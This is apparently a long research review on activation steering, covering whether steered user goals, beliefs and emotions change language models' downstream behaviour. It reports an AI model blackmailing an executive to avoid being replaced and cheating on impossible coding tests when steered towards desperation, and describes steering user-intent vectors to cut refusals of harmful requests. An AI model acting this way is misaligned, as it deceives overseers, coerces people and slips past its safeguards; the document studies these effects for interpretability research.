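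Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, combined about 27,000 real conversations with about 31,000 adversarial prompts. After each conversation, the model answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income and whether the user meant harm, and its answers served as the training labels. The researchers then trained one map to compress the model's activation into 128 numbers and another to write those numbers into a second copy of the model. They trained both maps to make this copy, which received only the questions, give the same answers as the first. The order of the options varied, so the maps could not succeed by always making the same letter more likely.

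The resulting vectors also affected refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the represented intent from adversarial to benign lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 62%, with the requests unchanged. Random vectors of the same size and shifts in the user's represented gender had much smaller effects. None of the training questions was about refusal, and refusals share little wording with the answer options, so the drop looks like a genuine downstream effect.

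The cause of the increased compliance is less clear. The messages a model considers adversarial are largely the ones it refuses, so the vector may act on refusal directly. The intent direction is also almost the same as the directions for a user's trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and friendliness, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 among the four. The experiment can't show whether the model became more compliant because it took the user to be well-meaning or just pleasant.

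Changing word probabilities doesn't guarantee a change in the advice. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tried to remove stereotyped answers by steering models towards having no information about the user. For some attributes, this made the stereotyped group less likely as measured by word probability, but the models generally mentioned that group more often when answering indirect questions.

### Why an attribute is not a goal

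An attribute describes who the user is, and a goal is what they want to achieve. Someone with little money may want the cheapest way to Barcelona, or the fastest because their mother is in hospital there. The best advice differs even though their income is the same.

The difference between a user's goals and attributes matters for scoring. A goal gives the model a reason to prefer one recommendation, because some options achieve it and others don't. An attribute usually just makes certain goals more likely, and the model has to guess the rest. There is no correct outfit for a woman on a first date, so GPT-4 could judge only whether an outfit resembled what women are supposed to wear. That makes stereotyped association an obvious rival explanation. Benign intent is closer to a goal, but it means only that the user intends no harm.

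Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, studied a goal in the stricter sense: whether someone sharing a thing they have made wants it recognised or evaluated. Both versions of the message end with the same words, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the text before that differs. In one version the user says they rarely share their work but are proud of this piece, and in the other they ask for blunt criticism.

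Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each goal, trained a probe on the activation just before the model's reply, and tested it on a wording left out of training. In Qwen2.5-3B, which has 36 layers, accuracy rose from 74% at layer 6 to 100% at layer 24. A classifier based only on the words scored 48%, about chance. Probe accuracy also reached 100% in five other models, the largest with 14 billion parameters.

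The word-based classifier was bound to do poorly on new wordings because it treats "flaws" and "weaknesses" as unrelated. A baseline that recognises synonyms would be harder to beat. Kwon's test with unstated goals is more informative. In that test, the birdhouse was either a present for the user's mother, which implies that the user wants appreciation, or a portfolio piece, which implies that the user wants scrutiny. The probe got 87% to 95% right, compared with 65% for the word-based classifier. Some of the probe's accuracy may come from a present being a warmer subject than a portfolio. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, accuracy was 83% in one model and 63% in another.

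### Steering towards praise or criticism

Although Qwen2.5-3B represented the user's goal, it often failed to act on it. When the user wanted recognition, the model gave it only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. Kwon therefore tried to steer the model towards the user's goal.

The usual vector, the difference in mean activations, failed at layer 24, where the probe was most accurate. Stronger steering tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon suggests that the average activation for these messages also encodes the model's tendency to offer feedback on them. A vector made from the probe's weights worked at layer 30. As its strength doubled, the share of wishes honoured rose from 65% to 82% and then to 98%, but stronger steering made the text incoherent.

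Kwon changed both the vector and the layer, and acknowledges not having tested them separately. The layer may matter more, because steering with probe weights at layer 24 left the rate at 67%. A difference in means might also have worked at layer 30. We would also expect steering to succeed at late layers if it mostly changed the reply's opening words. According to the logit lens, words that open a congratulatory reply began to gain probability only at layer 28.

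Six models showed the following results, with the layer chosen separately for each.

| Model | Wishes for recognition honoured without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

Only the first three models had a sizable fault to correct. In the others, the gains are small enough to be due to chance. For Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, Kwon also chose the settings on half of the objects and tested them on the other half. Performance on the second half still improved, from 70% to 100% for Qwen2.5-3B and from 53% to 87% for Llama-3.1-8B.

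### Did the vector only suppress feedback?

Kwon counted a wish as honoured if a search for certain phrases found no offer of feedback in the reply. A vector that made phrases such as "here are a few tips" less likely would score well on this measure, whatever the model represented about the user. The main test also states the wish in the message, so the vector only has to strengthen something the model has just read.

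Human raters confirmed that the replies changed, so the phrase search didn't create the effect. Three people, including Kwon, labelled 60 replies without knowing which were steered, and they agreed well. By majority vote, steering raised the share of wishes honoured from 71% to 100%. But the raters would have seen the same improvement if steering had only suppressed feedback phrases.

Kwon's second check used sentence embeddings, which compare the general meaning of a reply with examples of feedback and acknowledgement. On a small sample, it gave almost the same rates as the phrase search. On the full set, however, it scored unsteered Qwen2.5-7B at 90% instead of 60%, which would leave little to correct. Kwon attributes this to the embeddings misclassifying warm replies as lacking feedback. The human ratings support this explanation, because they agreed better with the phrase search than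 with the embeddings.

Kwon relies most on a comparison between the steering vector and a direction for the behaviour itself, which came from a second probe trained only on whether a reply offered feedback. In the three models with the fault, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.09 to 0.13 (0 means perpendicular). Kwon concludes that the vector acts on the represented goal and not on a general tendency to give feedback.

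The evidence seems weaker than that. At full strength in Qwen2.5-3B, the steering vector was as long as a typical activation at that layer, so a cosine of 0.1 with the feedback direction still moves the activation along that direction by a tenth of its usual length, which may not be negligible. More importantly, a vector perpendicular to the feedback direction at layer 30 can still suppress feedback once the remaining layers process it. It would help to also steer with the feedback direction and compare the replies.

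Random vectors also had surprisingly large effects. Kwon steered replies to 24 messages towards evaluation and towards recognition, and counted how many more offered feedback when steered towards evaluation. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 14 with the real vector and 13 with the strongest of 48 random vectors of the same length. No random vector had as large an effect as the real one, so chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.02). But steering with a vector that has no particular meaning can evidently change how much feedback the model gives.

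The results also depend on the length of the reply, and the percentages in the table come from the first 40 tokens. In a related test on Qwen2.5-3B, only 3 of 24 steered replies had offered feedback after 45 tokens, but 17 had after 100. Steering this model towards recognition mostly delayed the unwanted feedback.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the effect lasted for 100 tokens and was just as large when Kwon excluded the first sentence of each reply. Kwon takes this as evidence that steering changes more than the opening. But the model still generated the rest of each reply with that sentence in context, and a reply that begins with congratulations is likely to continue in the same tone. Giving the steered and unsteered models the same first sentence would be a better test.

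Kwon then applied the recognition vector when users had explicitly asked for criticism. In the two Qwen models, the share of replies offering feedback dropped from 77% to 7% and from 80% to 12%. In Llama-3.1-8B it dropped from 68% to 42%. Kwon interprets this as the steered goal overriding the request. A true change of goal should have this effect, but so should a vector that suppresses feedback. Either way, this is a serious drawback for using the vector in a product, because users who ask about flaws may hear only praise.

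Here, Kwon measured only whether the model gives feedback, and the target outcome is that it doesn't. If a user wants recognition, the model also has reason to do other things, such as ask how long the birdhouse took or suggest a friend who would like to see it. Suppressing feedback would not produce those responses.

In another of Kwon's contrasts, the user described a difficulty and wanted either support or help, and only the context implied which. This contrast resembles ordinary conversation more than Kwon's others do, since people seldom say what they want from a reply. Probes identified the goal 71% to 86% of the time, compared with 57% for the word-based classifier. But in the two models where Kwon compared steering with random vectors, the random vectors changed the replies just as much. A probe can evidently detect a goal in the activations even when steering along the corresponding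 direction has no specific effect.

### Changing what the model takes the request to be

A request is also different from a goal. Two people can both ask for a haiku about a cellphone, one as a joke for a friend and the other as homework. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) tried to change the request a model acts on without changing the prompt. The prompt asked for a haiku on one topic, such as a cellphone, and the intervention supplied another, such as a quark.

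Standard steering never produced a coherent switch of topic. Ou took the mean activation for a topic, subtracted the mean over all eight topics, and added the result at one layer throughout the reply. The main comparison tested eight pairs of topics at two layers and two strengths. In 26 of the 32 cases the text collapsed into repetition, and in the other six the model stayed on the original topic. Adding the vector at many layers at once didn't help.

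Ou's alternative copies much more of the model's state. It runs the model on "Write a haiku about a quark" and records the activations at the prompt's last few positions across a range of layers. It then removes a component that such prompts share and adds the remainder at the matching layers and positions while the model processes the cellphone prompt. The intervention ends before the model generates its first word.

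With this method, four reasoning models wrote about the injected topic in 95 of 96 replies. When Ou had six models repeat the request word for word, they named the injected topic in 47 of 48 cases.

It isn't clear which difference between the two methods mattered. The alternative stopped at the end of the prompt, while standard steering continued at every token of the reply, which may itself have caused the repetition. A fairer comparison would apply both for the same length of time.

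The successful switches are also weak evidence about inference, because a haiku about quarks and a request that names quarks both mention the topic explicitly. Once a model has written in its reasoning that it needs a haiku about a quark, that text is enough to explain the poem. The recorded state also comes from a model that was about to write about quarks, so it may already contain some of those words. The flag experiments had a similar problem.

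Ou's tests of language and format go a little further. An injected instruction to write only in French made the model answer an English prompt in French, and an instruction to reply with a sonnet made it write fourteen lines instead of a haiku. Making the word "sonnet" more likely does not directly produce fourteen lines, though a model that first writes "sonnet" in its reasoning may then compose one. Ou reports one representative reply from a single model for each combination of instruction and follow-up. In these tests, the model follows an instruction but doesn't have to infer the user's goal.

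### A cleaner test of a represented user goal

A better test would steer towards a goal and measure several recommendations that follow from it. In an invented example, a user writes, "I'm taking my husband to Barcelona in May. We share a flat and a bank account. Should I have the train tickets posted to us or pick them up at the station?" She doesn't say what matters most to her. She may want to surprise him, or to arrange the trip with as little effort as possible.

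She should pick up the tickets if they are a surprise, because her husband might open the post, but have them posted if she wants to save effort. These two goals also affect the answers to other questions.

| Question | Answer if she wants a surprise | Answer if she wants to save effort |
|---|---|---|
| "Post or station?" | "Station" | "Post" |
| "Should I use our joint card, which is saved on the site, or go and pay in cash?" | "Cash" | "Card" |
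| "He's at sea until the day we leave. Post or station?" | "Post" | "Post" |
| "I've decided to have them posted. Which box do I tick, post or station?" | "Post" | "Post" |

The first two questions measure whether the goal changes the advice. "Station" and "cash" share no vocabulary with surprises, although the items would still need the usual screening. To give these answers, the model has to combine the goal with facts about shared letterboxes and bank statements. Her age, income and gender are the same under both goals, so assumptions about what kind of person she is can't explain the difference.

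In the third question, the husband can't see the post, so even a user planning a surprise has no reason to go to the station. If steering still produces "Station", the vector probably promotes the word itself or a habit of avoiding the post. The fourth question tests for the problem Kwon found, where steering overrides an explicit request.

To build the vector, one could borrow Kwon's matched messages and set the goal in an earlier sentence. The examples should concern other occasions, such as birthday presents and parties, and leave out travel, post and payment. It would be wise to include real conversations too, because Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on explicit statements about the user averaged at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. A vector made only from sentences like "I want it to be a surprise" may therefore miss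 the representation a model forms when it has to infer the goal.

The control vector should raise "surprise", "secret" and similar words by the same amount, and a prompt that states the goal should set the ceiling. If there is semantic uptake, steering from effort to surprise should change the first two answers and leave the last two alone, and steering the other way should reverse the first two. If the first two change but the fourth also becomes "Station", the goal may well have influenced the advice, but the model's answers no longer reflect what the user said.

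## Does a steered belief or mood carry over to separate judgements and actions?

Steering towards a topic such as weddings is fairly easy to check, because any text about weddings counts as a success. Steering towards a belief is harder to check, because the belief should make some other statements more probable, make others less probable and leave the rest alone. Suppose a researcher steers a model to represent that the station is closed today. The model should then rate "Trains leave from here this afternoon" as less probable and "Travellers will need another route" as more probable, while the probabilities it gives to statements about the museum's opening hours shouldn't change. A vector that only made the word "closed" more likely would be unlikely to produce all three results.

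An action depends on a goal as well as a belief. A gardener who expects rain leaves the seedlings outside, while a neighbour who also expects rain brings in the washing. To predict what either will do, a model has to combine the belief with the person's situation. This is harder than the two-hop swaps, where the model only had to recall a different fact about the new concept.

### Moving a premise and reading the hypothesis

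Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. They used EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions paired with facts that support the answers. In one prompt, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Two premises follow, both labelled as correct: New York is in the northern hemisphere, and December falls in winter there. The last line labels one of the two answers as correct or incorrect. The premises entail "December" and contradict "June".

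The researchers used several methods to look for a truth direction in the activations. The simplest was to take the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements. Both groups contain the labels "correct" and "incorrect", since calling a wrong answer incorrect is a true statement. The effects of the two words should therefore largely cancel out, so the direction is less likely to merely separate one label from the other.

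In Llama2-13b, Schouten and colleagues took premises that the prompt called correct and moved the activations of only the label and the full stop after it towards "false". They did this at layers 8 to 14, then measured how true the model represented the answer as being. Entailed answers became less probable and contradicted answers more probable, as logic requires. The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed answers. Changing the label in the text from "correct" to "incorrect" lowered the probability of entailed answers by slightly more than 30 points in the smaller Llama2-7b, at least with probes trained on prompts that included premises.

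The opposite signs matter more than the size of the effect. Later tokens might simply copy the "false" component from the premise, but the scoring method makes that a poor explanation. For each answer H, the score is

p(H) = ½ [1 + p("H is correct") − p("H is incorrect")]

If copying lowered both terms by the same amount, the score would not change. If copying did lower the score, it should lower it for both entailed and contradicted answers.

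However, the effects could have the right signs simply because a premise and an answer share words. One of the New York premises mentions December, and so does the right answer. If the edit just steers the model away from the answer that mentions December and towards the only other option, it would lower the entailed answer and raise the contradicted one without any reasoning about winter or daylight. Premises that share no words with either answer would test this.

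The probes also responded to irrelevant text. In Llama2-7b, replacing the premises with unrelated ones changed the probability of the answer by more than half as much as the real premises did, and for some probes by about as much. The steering experiment therefore needs a similar control, in which one steers an unrelated premise by the same amount and checks that the answer does not change.

Another limitation is that Schouten and colleagues measured the effect along the same direction they had used to shift the premise. The result is evidence that one represented belief influences another, but it doesn't show that the model would answer the question differently, which a test of downstream inference has to measure.

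### What a character believes and what she does

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) did measure answers, after steering a belief held by a character in a story. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. A coworker then swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The model answers questions about what Noor believes or will do next. Without steering, Mistral-7B-Instruct was right about the character's belief 95% of the time when the character had seen the change, but only 33% of the time when the character hadn't. It tended to answer as if the characters knew everything in the story.

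The researchers steered individual attention heads. They gave the model each story followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and trained a probe on every head to classify the statement as true or false for Noor and true or false in fact. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their outputs in a chosen direction as the model answered. The most effective direction represented "true for the character, false in fact". Steering in this direction raised Mistral's accuracy on unseen changes from 33% to 66%, while random directions left it at 33%.

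These are still questions about the belief itself. Zhu and colleagues then applied the directions they had found on belief questions to questions about actions. The table gives the share of correct answers about actions. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

| Model and direction | Change unseen | Change seen | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, unsteered | 30% | 92% | 26% |
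| Mistral-7B, random | 31% | 93% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 40% | 90% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-7B, unsteered | 48% | 77% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-7B, random | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 57% | 75% | 37% |

The predicted actions changed, but by much less than the answers about belief. The belief directions also did nearly as well as directions trained specifically on actions, which reached 41% and 60% on unseen changes. This suggests that the model relies on something in common when answering the two kinds of question.

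A boost to particular words does not explain this result well, because the same directions had to work across stories about different objects, and nothing in them represents oat milk. A bias towards whatever was true at the start of the story is a more plausible explanation, since it would produce the right answer whenever the character misses the change. But it should also produce more wrong answers when she sees the change, and accuracy in those cases fell by only two points. The model may have been more certain in those cases, though, and so harder to sway. The prompt also includes both options, so the vector only has to help the model choose between them.

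The gains are small, and in DeepSeek a random direction lowered the score by six points, so a rise of nine points is less impressive. Results were worse on a third task, where the model must infer the character's belief from her actions. In Mistral, the belief direction raised accuracy from 22% to 38% when the character had not seen a change, but lowered it from 91% to 73% when she had. That looks much more like a bias than a better grasp of what the character knows.

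### Injecting gratitude instead of writing about it

Psychologists find out which judgements a mood affects by inducing it in people, often by asking them to write about an event. They need experiments because a mood doesn't entail conclusions the way a premise does. This gives steering experiments a useful standard, since the vector should change the same answers as the writing task does, by similar amounts.

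Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, made this comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model answered a survey in the role of each of 100 real people, using profiles in the prompt. In the written version, it first described a time when it felt grateful or, as a baseline, its morning routine. Another writing task contrasted an event outside the person's control with one they controlled. In the injected version, the model skipped the writing and answered while Fan added a vector at three middle layers. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between human participants' texts about the target state and their baseline texts, about 500 texts in all.

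Much like the ladder of test items described earlier, the survey goes from the state itself to something close to it, then to something further away. The gratitude survey goes from feeling "grateful" to feeling moved or uplifted, then to concern for people whom tariffs might hurt. The survey on control goes from feeling in control to mental fatigue, then to a wish for predictability. The table shows average changes on seven-point scales. Changes under injection are relative to the same shortened survey without a vector.

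| Measure | Writing | Injection, strength 2.5 | Injection, strength 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling grateful | +1.10 | +0.70 | +1.85 |
| Feeling moved or uplifted | +0.58 | +0.97 | +2.03 |
| Concern about tariffs | +0.03 | +0.18 | +0.53 |
| Feeling in control | −0.63 | −1.30 | −1.42 |
| Fatigue | +0.42 | +1.09 | +1.42 |
| Wish for predictability | +0.11 | −0.05 | −0.11 |

Fan concludes that injection can replace the writing task on some measures but not all. In the gratitude survey, a strength of about 2.7 produces the same level of reported gratitude as the writing task, but the model then reports feeling more moved and uplifted than it does after writing, so no single strength reproduces the whole pattern. In the test of feeling a lack of control, even the weakest injection had a larger effect than the writing task on the first two measures.

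The first row is no evidence of semantic uptake. Fan averaged activations over every token in the example texts, including the instruction to recall feeling "sincerely grateful for someone's kindness or help", and then surveyed the model on how grateful it feels. The second measure also shares the word "help" with that instruction, because one of its items is a desire to help others. A simple classifier could perfectly separate the gratitude texts from the morning routines by vocabulary alone.

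Another problem with the gratitude results is that no item in that survey is reverse-scored, so a vector that merely made high numbers more likely would raise gratitude, elevation and concern about tariffs together. The survey on control is better in this respect, because the vector lowered the sense of control while raising fatigue, and three of the nine fatigue items are reverse-scored. A general preference for high or low numbers can't easily explain that pattern, although general gloominess could. The fatigue items are also odd in the injected version, since they are about how it felt to recall and describe an event that the model never described.

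The wish for predictability is the closest thing in the study to an unmentioned downstream inference. People who lack control would plausibly want more predictability, and the items measuring it mention things like changing plans at the last moment, not control. Yet injecting a lack of control had no reliable effect on this measure at three of the four strengths, and at the highest it lowered the score by 0.46, the opposite of the expected direction. Injecting the reverse vector, for being in control, lowered the score by 0.55, as expected, but the writing task produced no reliable change, so there was no established effect for the vector to reproduce.

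Fan's eight conditions don't include a random vector, which would help show whether any sufficiently large disturbance pulls answers towards the middle of the scale. If so, both vectors would reduce the wish for predictability, which starts at 5.3 out of 7. But the lack-of-control vector had almost no effect on this measure at the strength where the in-control vector lowered it, so disturbance is not an obvious explanation.

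Other studies should copy Fan's no-vector control. Removing the writing task alone raised the feeling of being moved from 3.12 to 3.51 and lowered concern about tariffs from 6.49 to 6.07. An experimenter who compared the injected survey with the original baseline would have attributed these changes to the vector, when they came from shortening the prompt.

### Desperation without desperate words

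An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives better evidence that steering an emotion can change what a model does, not just how it rates itself. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had the model write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across emotions, and removed components that varied strongly in emotionally neutral text.

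The resulting vectors promote emotional words. Under the logit lens, the top words for the "desperate" vector include "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt", so steering may be inserting such words.

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes an effect that is harder to explain that way. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly but could pass by cheating, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossible time limit. In one unsteered run, the model noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that worked only for such lists. The model cheated more often when steered towards desperation and less often when steered towards calm.

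The model's text differed depending on how the researchers raised the rate of cheating. Steering away from calm produced outbursts in capital letters and open deliberation about whether it was supposed to cheat. Steering towards desperation increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's reasoning was composed and had no visible emotional markers. In those cases, desperate wording in the reasoning can't have caused the cheating.

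This result meets most of the conditions for an unmentioned downstream inference. Code that exploits a flaw in a test shares no vocabulary with desperation, and the vector came from stories, not from programming. Calm had the opposite effect, which makes general damage an unlikely cause. But Anthropic reports composed reasoning only in "some cases", and the argument depends heavily on how many there were. If cheating rose mainly in runs with emotional language, the composed runs might be cheating that would have happened without steering. Comparing cheating rates with and without steering, after excluding every run that contains a screened word, would test this. Steering with a vector matched on "urgent" and "bankrupt" would also test whether a sense of hurry is enough.

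It is also debatable whether cheating counts as an inference. Desperate people in stories often cut corners, so the model may have learned a direct association between desperation and cheating. Still, that association would have to be fairly abstract, because a tendency to write about cheating isn't enough to work out which shortcut will pass a particular set of tests.

The same researchers tested an early version of the model as an office email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned of an executive's affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, more often when steered towards desperation and less often when steered towards calm. Moderate anger also increased blackmail, but strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which suits anger but lost the model its leverage. But the emails already contain desperate language, so the desperation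 vector may have strengthened something the model had just read.

A simpler experiment has the advantage of one-letter answers. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model which of two activities it preferred, A or B, for all pairs of 64 activities. They then added an emotion vector while the model read half of the activities. On the Elo scale, which is used for chess ratings, the "blissful" vector raised an activity by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual version of the scale, the model would choose an activity about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively, if it would otherwise choose it half the time. Each pair appeared in both orders, so a bias towards one letter can't explain these shifts. But preferring the activity marked as blissful follows closely from the vector's own meaning, much like choosing the coach because the question calls it cheap.

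### Why readable is not the same as writable

Steering along a probe's direction doesn't always change what the probe reads from the activations, although several of these experiments were based on the assumption that it would. Zhu and colleagues found heads from which a probe could read the character's belief with more than 80% accuracy, yet steering along the direction for that belief alone gave a score of 30% on unseen changes, slightly below the unsteered 33%.

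Suppose a model stores its decision in two numbers, a and b, which are always equal. A probe that reads only a will predict the decision perfectly, but if the later layers use only b, adding to a won't change what the model does. The same can happen if the number the probe reads is a by-product of the decision, or if later layers can recover the original decision from other tokens.

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this difference in gpt-oss-20b. The model had to cross a small grid drawn in text, collecting a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. At each step it reasoned at length and then chose to go left, right, up or down. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and forced a choice to track how the model's preference developed. The model typically settled on its final choice about halfway through its reasoning.

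From the last 12 tokens before a forced choice, a probe could predict how decided the model was. Decisiveness here means

1 − H(π) / log 4

where π gives the probabilities of the four moves and H is their entropy. It is 0 if all four are equally likely and 1 if the model is certain. The probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for a baseline that used the length of the reasoning.

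Steering at those same tokens with a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector of equal length. Replacing the whole 12-token state with the state from a different decision worked better, but produced the intended move in only 20.8% of cases.

This is a weaker example of the gap between reading and writing than it first appears, because the probe and the vector concern different things. A model certain of going left is as decisive as one certain of going right, so a probe that reads decisiveness well gives little reason to expect the vector to control which way the model goes. The model could also still use the rest of its reasoning, which had a median length of 1,480 tokens. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no vector known to work in this model, and that their null result doesn't show that the activations have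 no causal role.

Their work raises another difficulty for tests of belief, which is that a model may represent the facts correctly and still act against them. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then chose to walk into it. The researchers also recorded 682 changes of preferred move during reasoning, together with the model's answers to six questions about its current state. In only 14 of these did any answer become right or wrong at the same time. They estimate the mismatch between belief and action as

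gap = (expected value of the best move) − (expected value of the chosen move)

with both values calculated under the belief that they decoded from the activations. On average the gap fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after it, even though the decoded belief became less precise. These figures are rough, since the researchers had to infer how much the model values each position from its own choices. The resulting value model predicted only 45% of new choices after reasoning and 29% before it, where guessing among four moves would give 25%.

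If actions follow beliefs this loosely without steering, a vector could change a belief but not the action. This is another reason to measure the ceiling by stating the belief in the prompt.

Words had a much stronger effect than vectors in the same experiment. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time when its original preference was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time even when it was at least 95% certain. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases. A steering vector that merely made the model write such a sentence would therefore appear to control its actions very well. For models that reason before they act, experimenters need to search the reasoning for the target belief or action before they attribute a change in behaviour to the vector's meaning.

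## When does a test of this kind mislead?

A test on unmentioned inferences gives a false positive if the steered model reaches the target answer without inferring it from the steered concept, for example by guessing. It gives a false negative if steering doesn't change the answer even though the vector represents the concept and the model could draw the inference. False negatives usually come from a problem with the intervention, such as adding the vector at the wrong layer.

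### Association without inference

Travel advice for people with little money often recommends midweek departures, so a model trained on enough of it could associate "poor traveller" with "Tuesday" without using any fact about fares. The answer shares no words with the concept, so it would pass a vocabulary screen. A vocabulary-matched control might also fail to detect the problem, because the concept itself, rather than its words, may trigger the association. The dentist question wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the association is limited to travel.

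One possible solution, proposed here, is to add a premise that should cancel the inference. Suppose a researcher steers the model to represent that the user wants to save money, and the user mentions that their employer has already paid for the ticket. The user still wants to save money, but the choice of day no longer affects what anyone pays. A model that infers its advice from the cost should stop recommending Tuesday, whereas one that relies on a simple association should still recommend it. Another version of the message makes the cost matter again but keeps much of the same vocabulary.

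| Sentence added to the travel question | Expected from association | Expected from inference |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" |
| "My employer has already paid for a ticket that's valid on either day." | "Tuesday" | "Friday" |
| "My employer pays for the ticket and takes the fare out of my wages." | "Tuesday" | "Tuesday" |

(Just writing "My employer is paying" would be ambiguous, because a thrifty user might want to save the employer's money as well.)

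The added sentences can change the answer even without steering, so each steered reply needs an unsteered comparison with the same sentence. Using the log-odds shift from earlier, the effect of the premise is

cancellation = (shift when the fare comes out of wages) − (shift when the ticket is already paid for)

If steering shifts the log-odds by 1.6 in one case and 0.2 in the other, the cancellation is 1.4. A pure association should give two similar shifts, and so a cancellation near zero.

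A cancellation near zero doesn't prove association, because the model may have drawn the inference and overlooked the premise that should cancel it. To check, the researcher can state in the prompt that the user wants to save money. If the model still recommends Tuesday when the ticket is already paid for, the item can't separate the two explanations. Strong steering can also override what the user says, as Kwon's recognition vector did when users had asked for criticism. The lowest strength that works without the premise is therefore best.

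It wouldn't work to reverse the background fact instead, by writing that fares are lower on Friday, because the vector could then act on words in the prompt.

### Does steering only strengthen the answer the model already favoured?

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, argue that vectors meant to represent qualities such as correctness or safety really track how likely the model already considers each answer. They define an answer basin as the set of all continuations that give the same answer. Its mass is their total probability:

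m(a) = sum of p(y) over all continuations y that give answer a

Take a vector that points from less likely answers towards more likely ones. Yu and colleagues predict that adding it multiplies the mass of the favoured answer by a larger factor than the mass of its rival. If g is the logarithm of that factor, the log-odds after steering are

log[m(a) / m(b)] + g(a) − g(b)

If a was ahead before steering, g(a) is larger than g(b), so the gap widens.

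They tested this prediction in Gemma-3-4B-PT, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, on questions about social bias and safety. Each vector was the average activation for correct answers minus the average for wrong ones. The same vector gave more help to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

This reversal is less surprising given how Yu and colleagues built the vectors. They used only questions on which the model already favoured the correct answer, so the vector could represent the difference between correct and wrong answers or the difference between favoured and unfavoured ones. A separate experiment, in which they trained linear probes on pairs of wrong answers to predict which one the model rated more likely, supports the hypothesis better. On new science questions with four options, the probe for Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer its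 highest score 78% of the time, though its training data had included no correct answers.

In a test of inferences, strengthening the model's existing preference could explain why it becomes more certain of "Tuesday" when it already leaned that way. It could also explain why a vector favours "Tuesday" on some items and "Friday" on others, depending on which the model initially preferred. But it wouldn't explain a switch from the favoured answer to another. For instance, when Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", the model had favoured "8" beforehand, so strengthening its preference could not have produced "6".

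A vector might pass the test by weakening whichever answer the model favours. This is a conjecture, because Yu and colleagues tested only positive steering strengths. If the question has only two options and the model initially favours "Friday", weakening that answer shifts the model towards "Tuesday", which looks just like uptake. Testing the vector in both directions would expose the problem. The reversed vector would strengthen the favoured answer, so when the prompt implies a poor user and the target is "Friday", it would only make "Tuesday" more likely.

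Including items on which the unsteered model is nearly undecided also helps. A vector that acts only on existing preferences should have little effect on these items, but one that carries the concept should still shift the model toward the target answer. So far, the steering evidence for the hypothesis comes from one small model choosing among fixed answers, and none of it concerns vectors for a user's circumstances or goals.

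### Explanations that come after the answer

A steering vector may directly make a model more likely to recommend "Tuesday", and the model may then generate a reason for that answer, such as lower midweek fares. The response would look as though the model had inferred the day of travel from the user's lack of money, even though it had not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that steering towards an answer can produce reasoning of this kind.

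Cox and colleagues gave five Gemma and Qwen models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The models reasoned in writing before answering. Cox and colleagues recorded activations at the last token before the reasoning began, then took the difference between the mean for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and the mean for those it answered "no". This direction predicted the eventual answer well on most tasks.

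They then steered the model towards the opposite answer on questions it had answered correctly. This changed more answers than steering with random perpendicular vectors of equal length. In one example, the model supported its new answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another, it correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then concluded that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

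A judge model classified the reasoning in replies where steering had produced a wrong answer. Cox and colleagues report the judge's labels for a random sample of 200 of these replies.

| Type of reasoning | Replies out of 200 |
|---|---|
| False premises, and the answer follows from them | 47 |
| True premises, but the answer doesn't follow | 40 |
| False premises, and the answer doesn't follow | 108 |
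| Apparently sound | 5 |

Coherent arguments from invented facts were common, but incoherent arguments from invented facts were more common. The sample includes replies produced under strong steering, which made this combination of faults more frequent. The judge gave the same label on a second run for 81.5% of the replies, so it was fairly consistent, but its labels could still be wrong.

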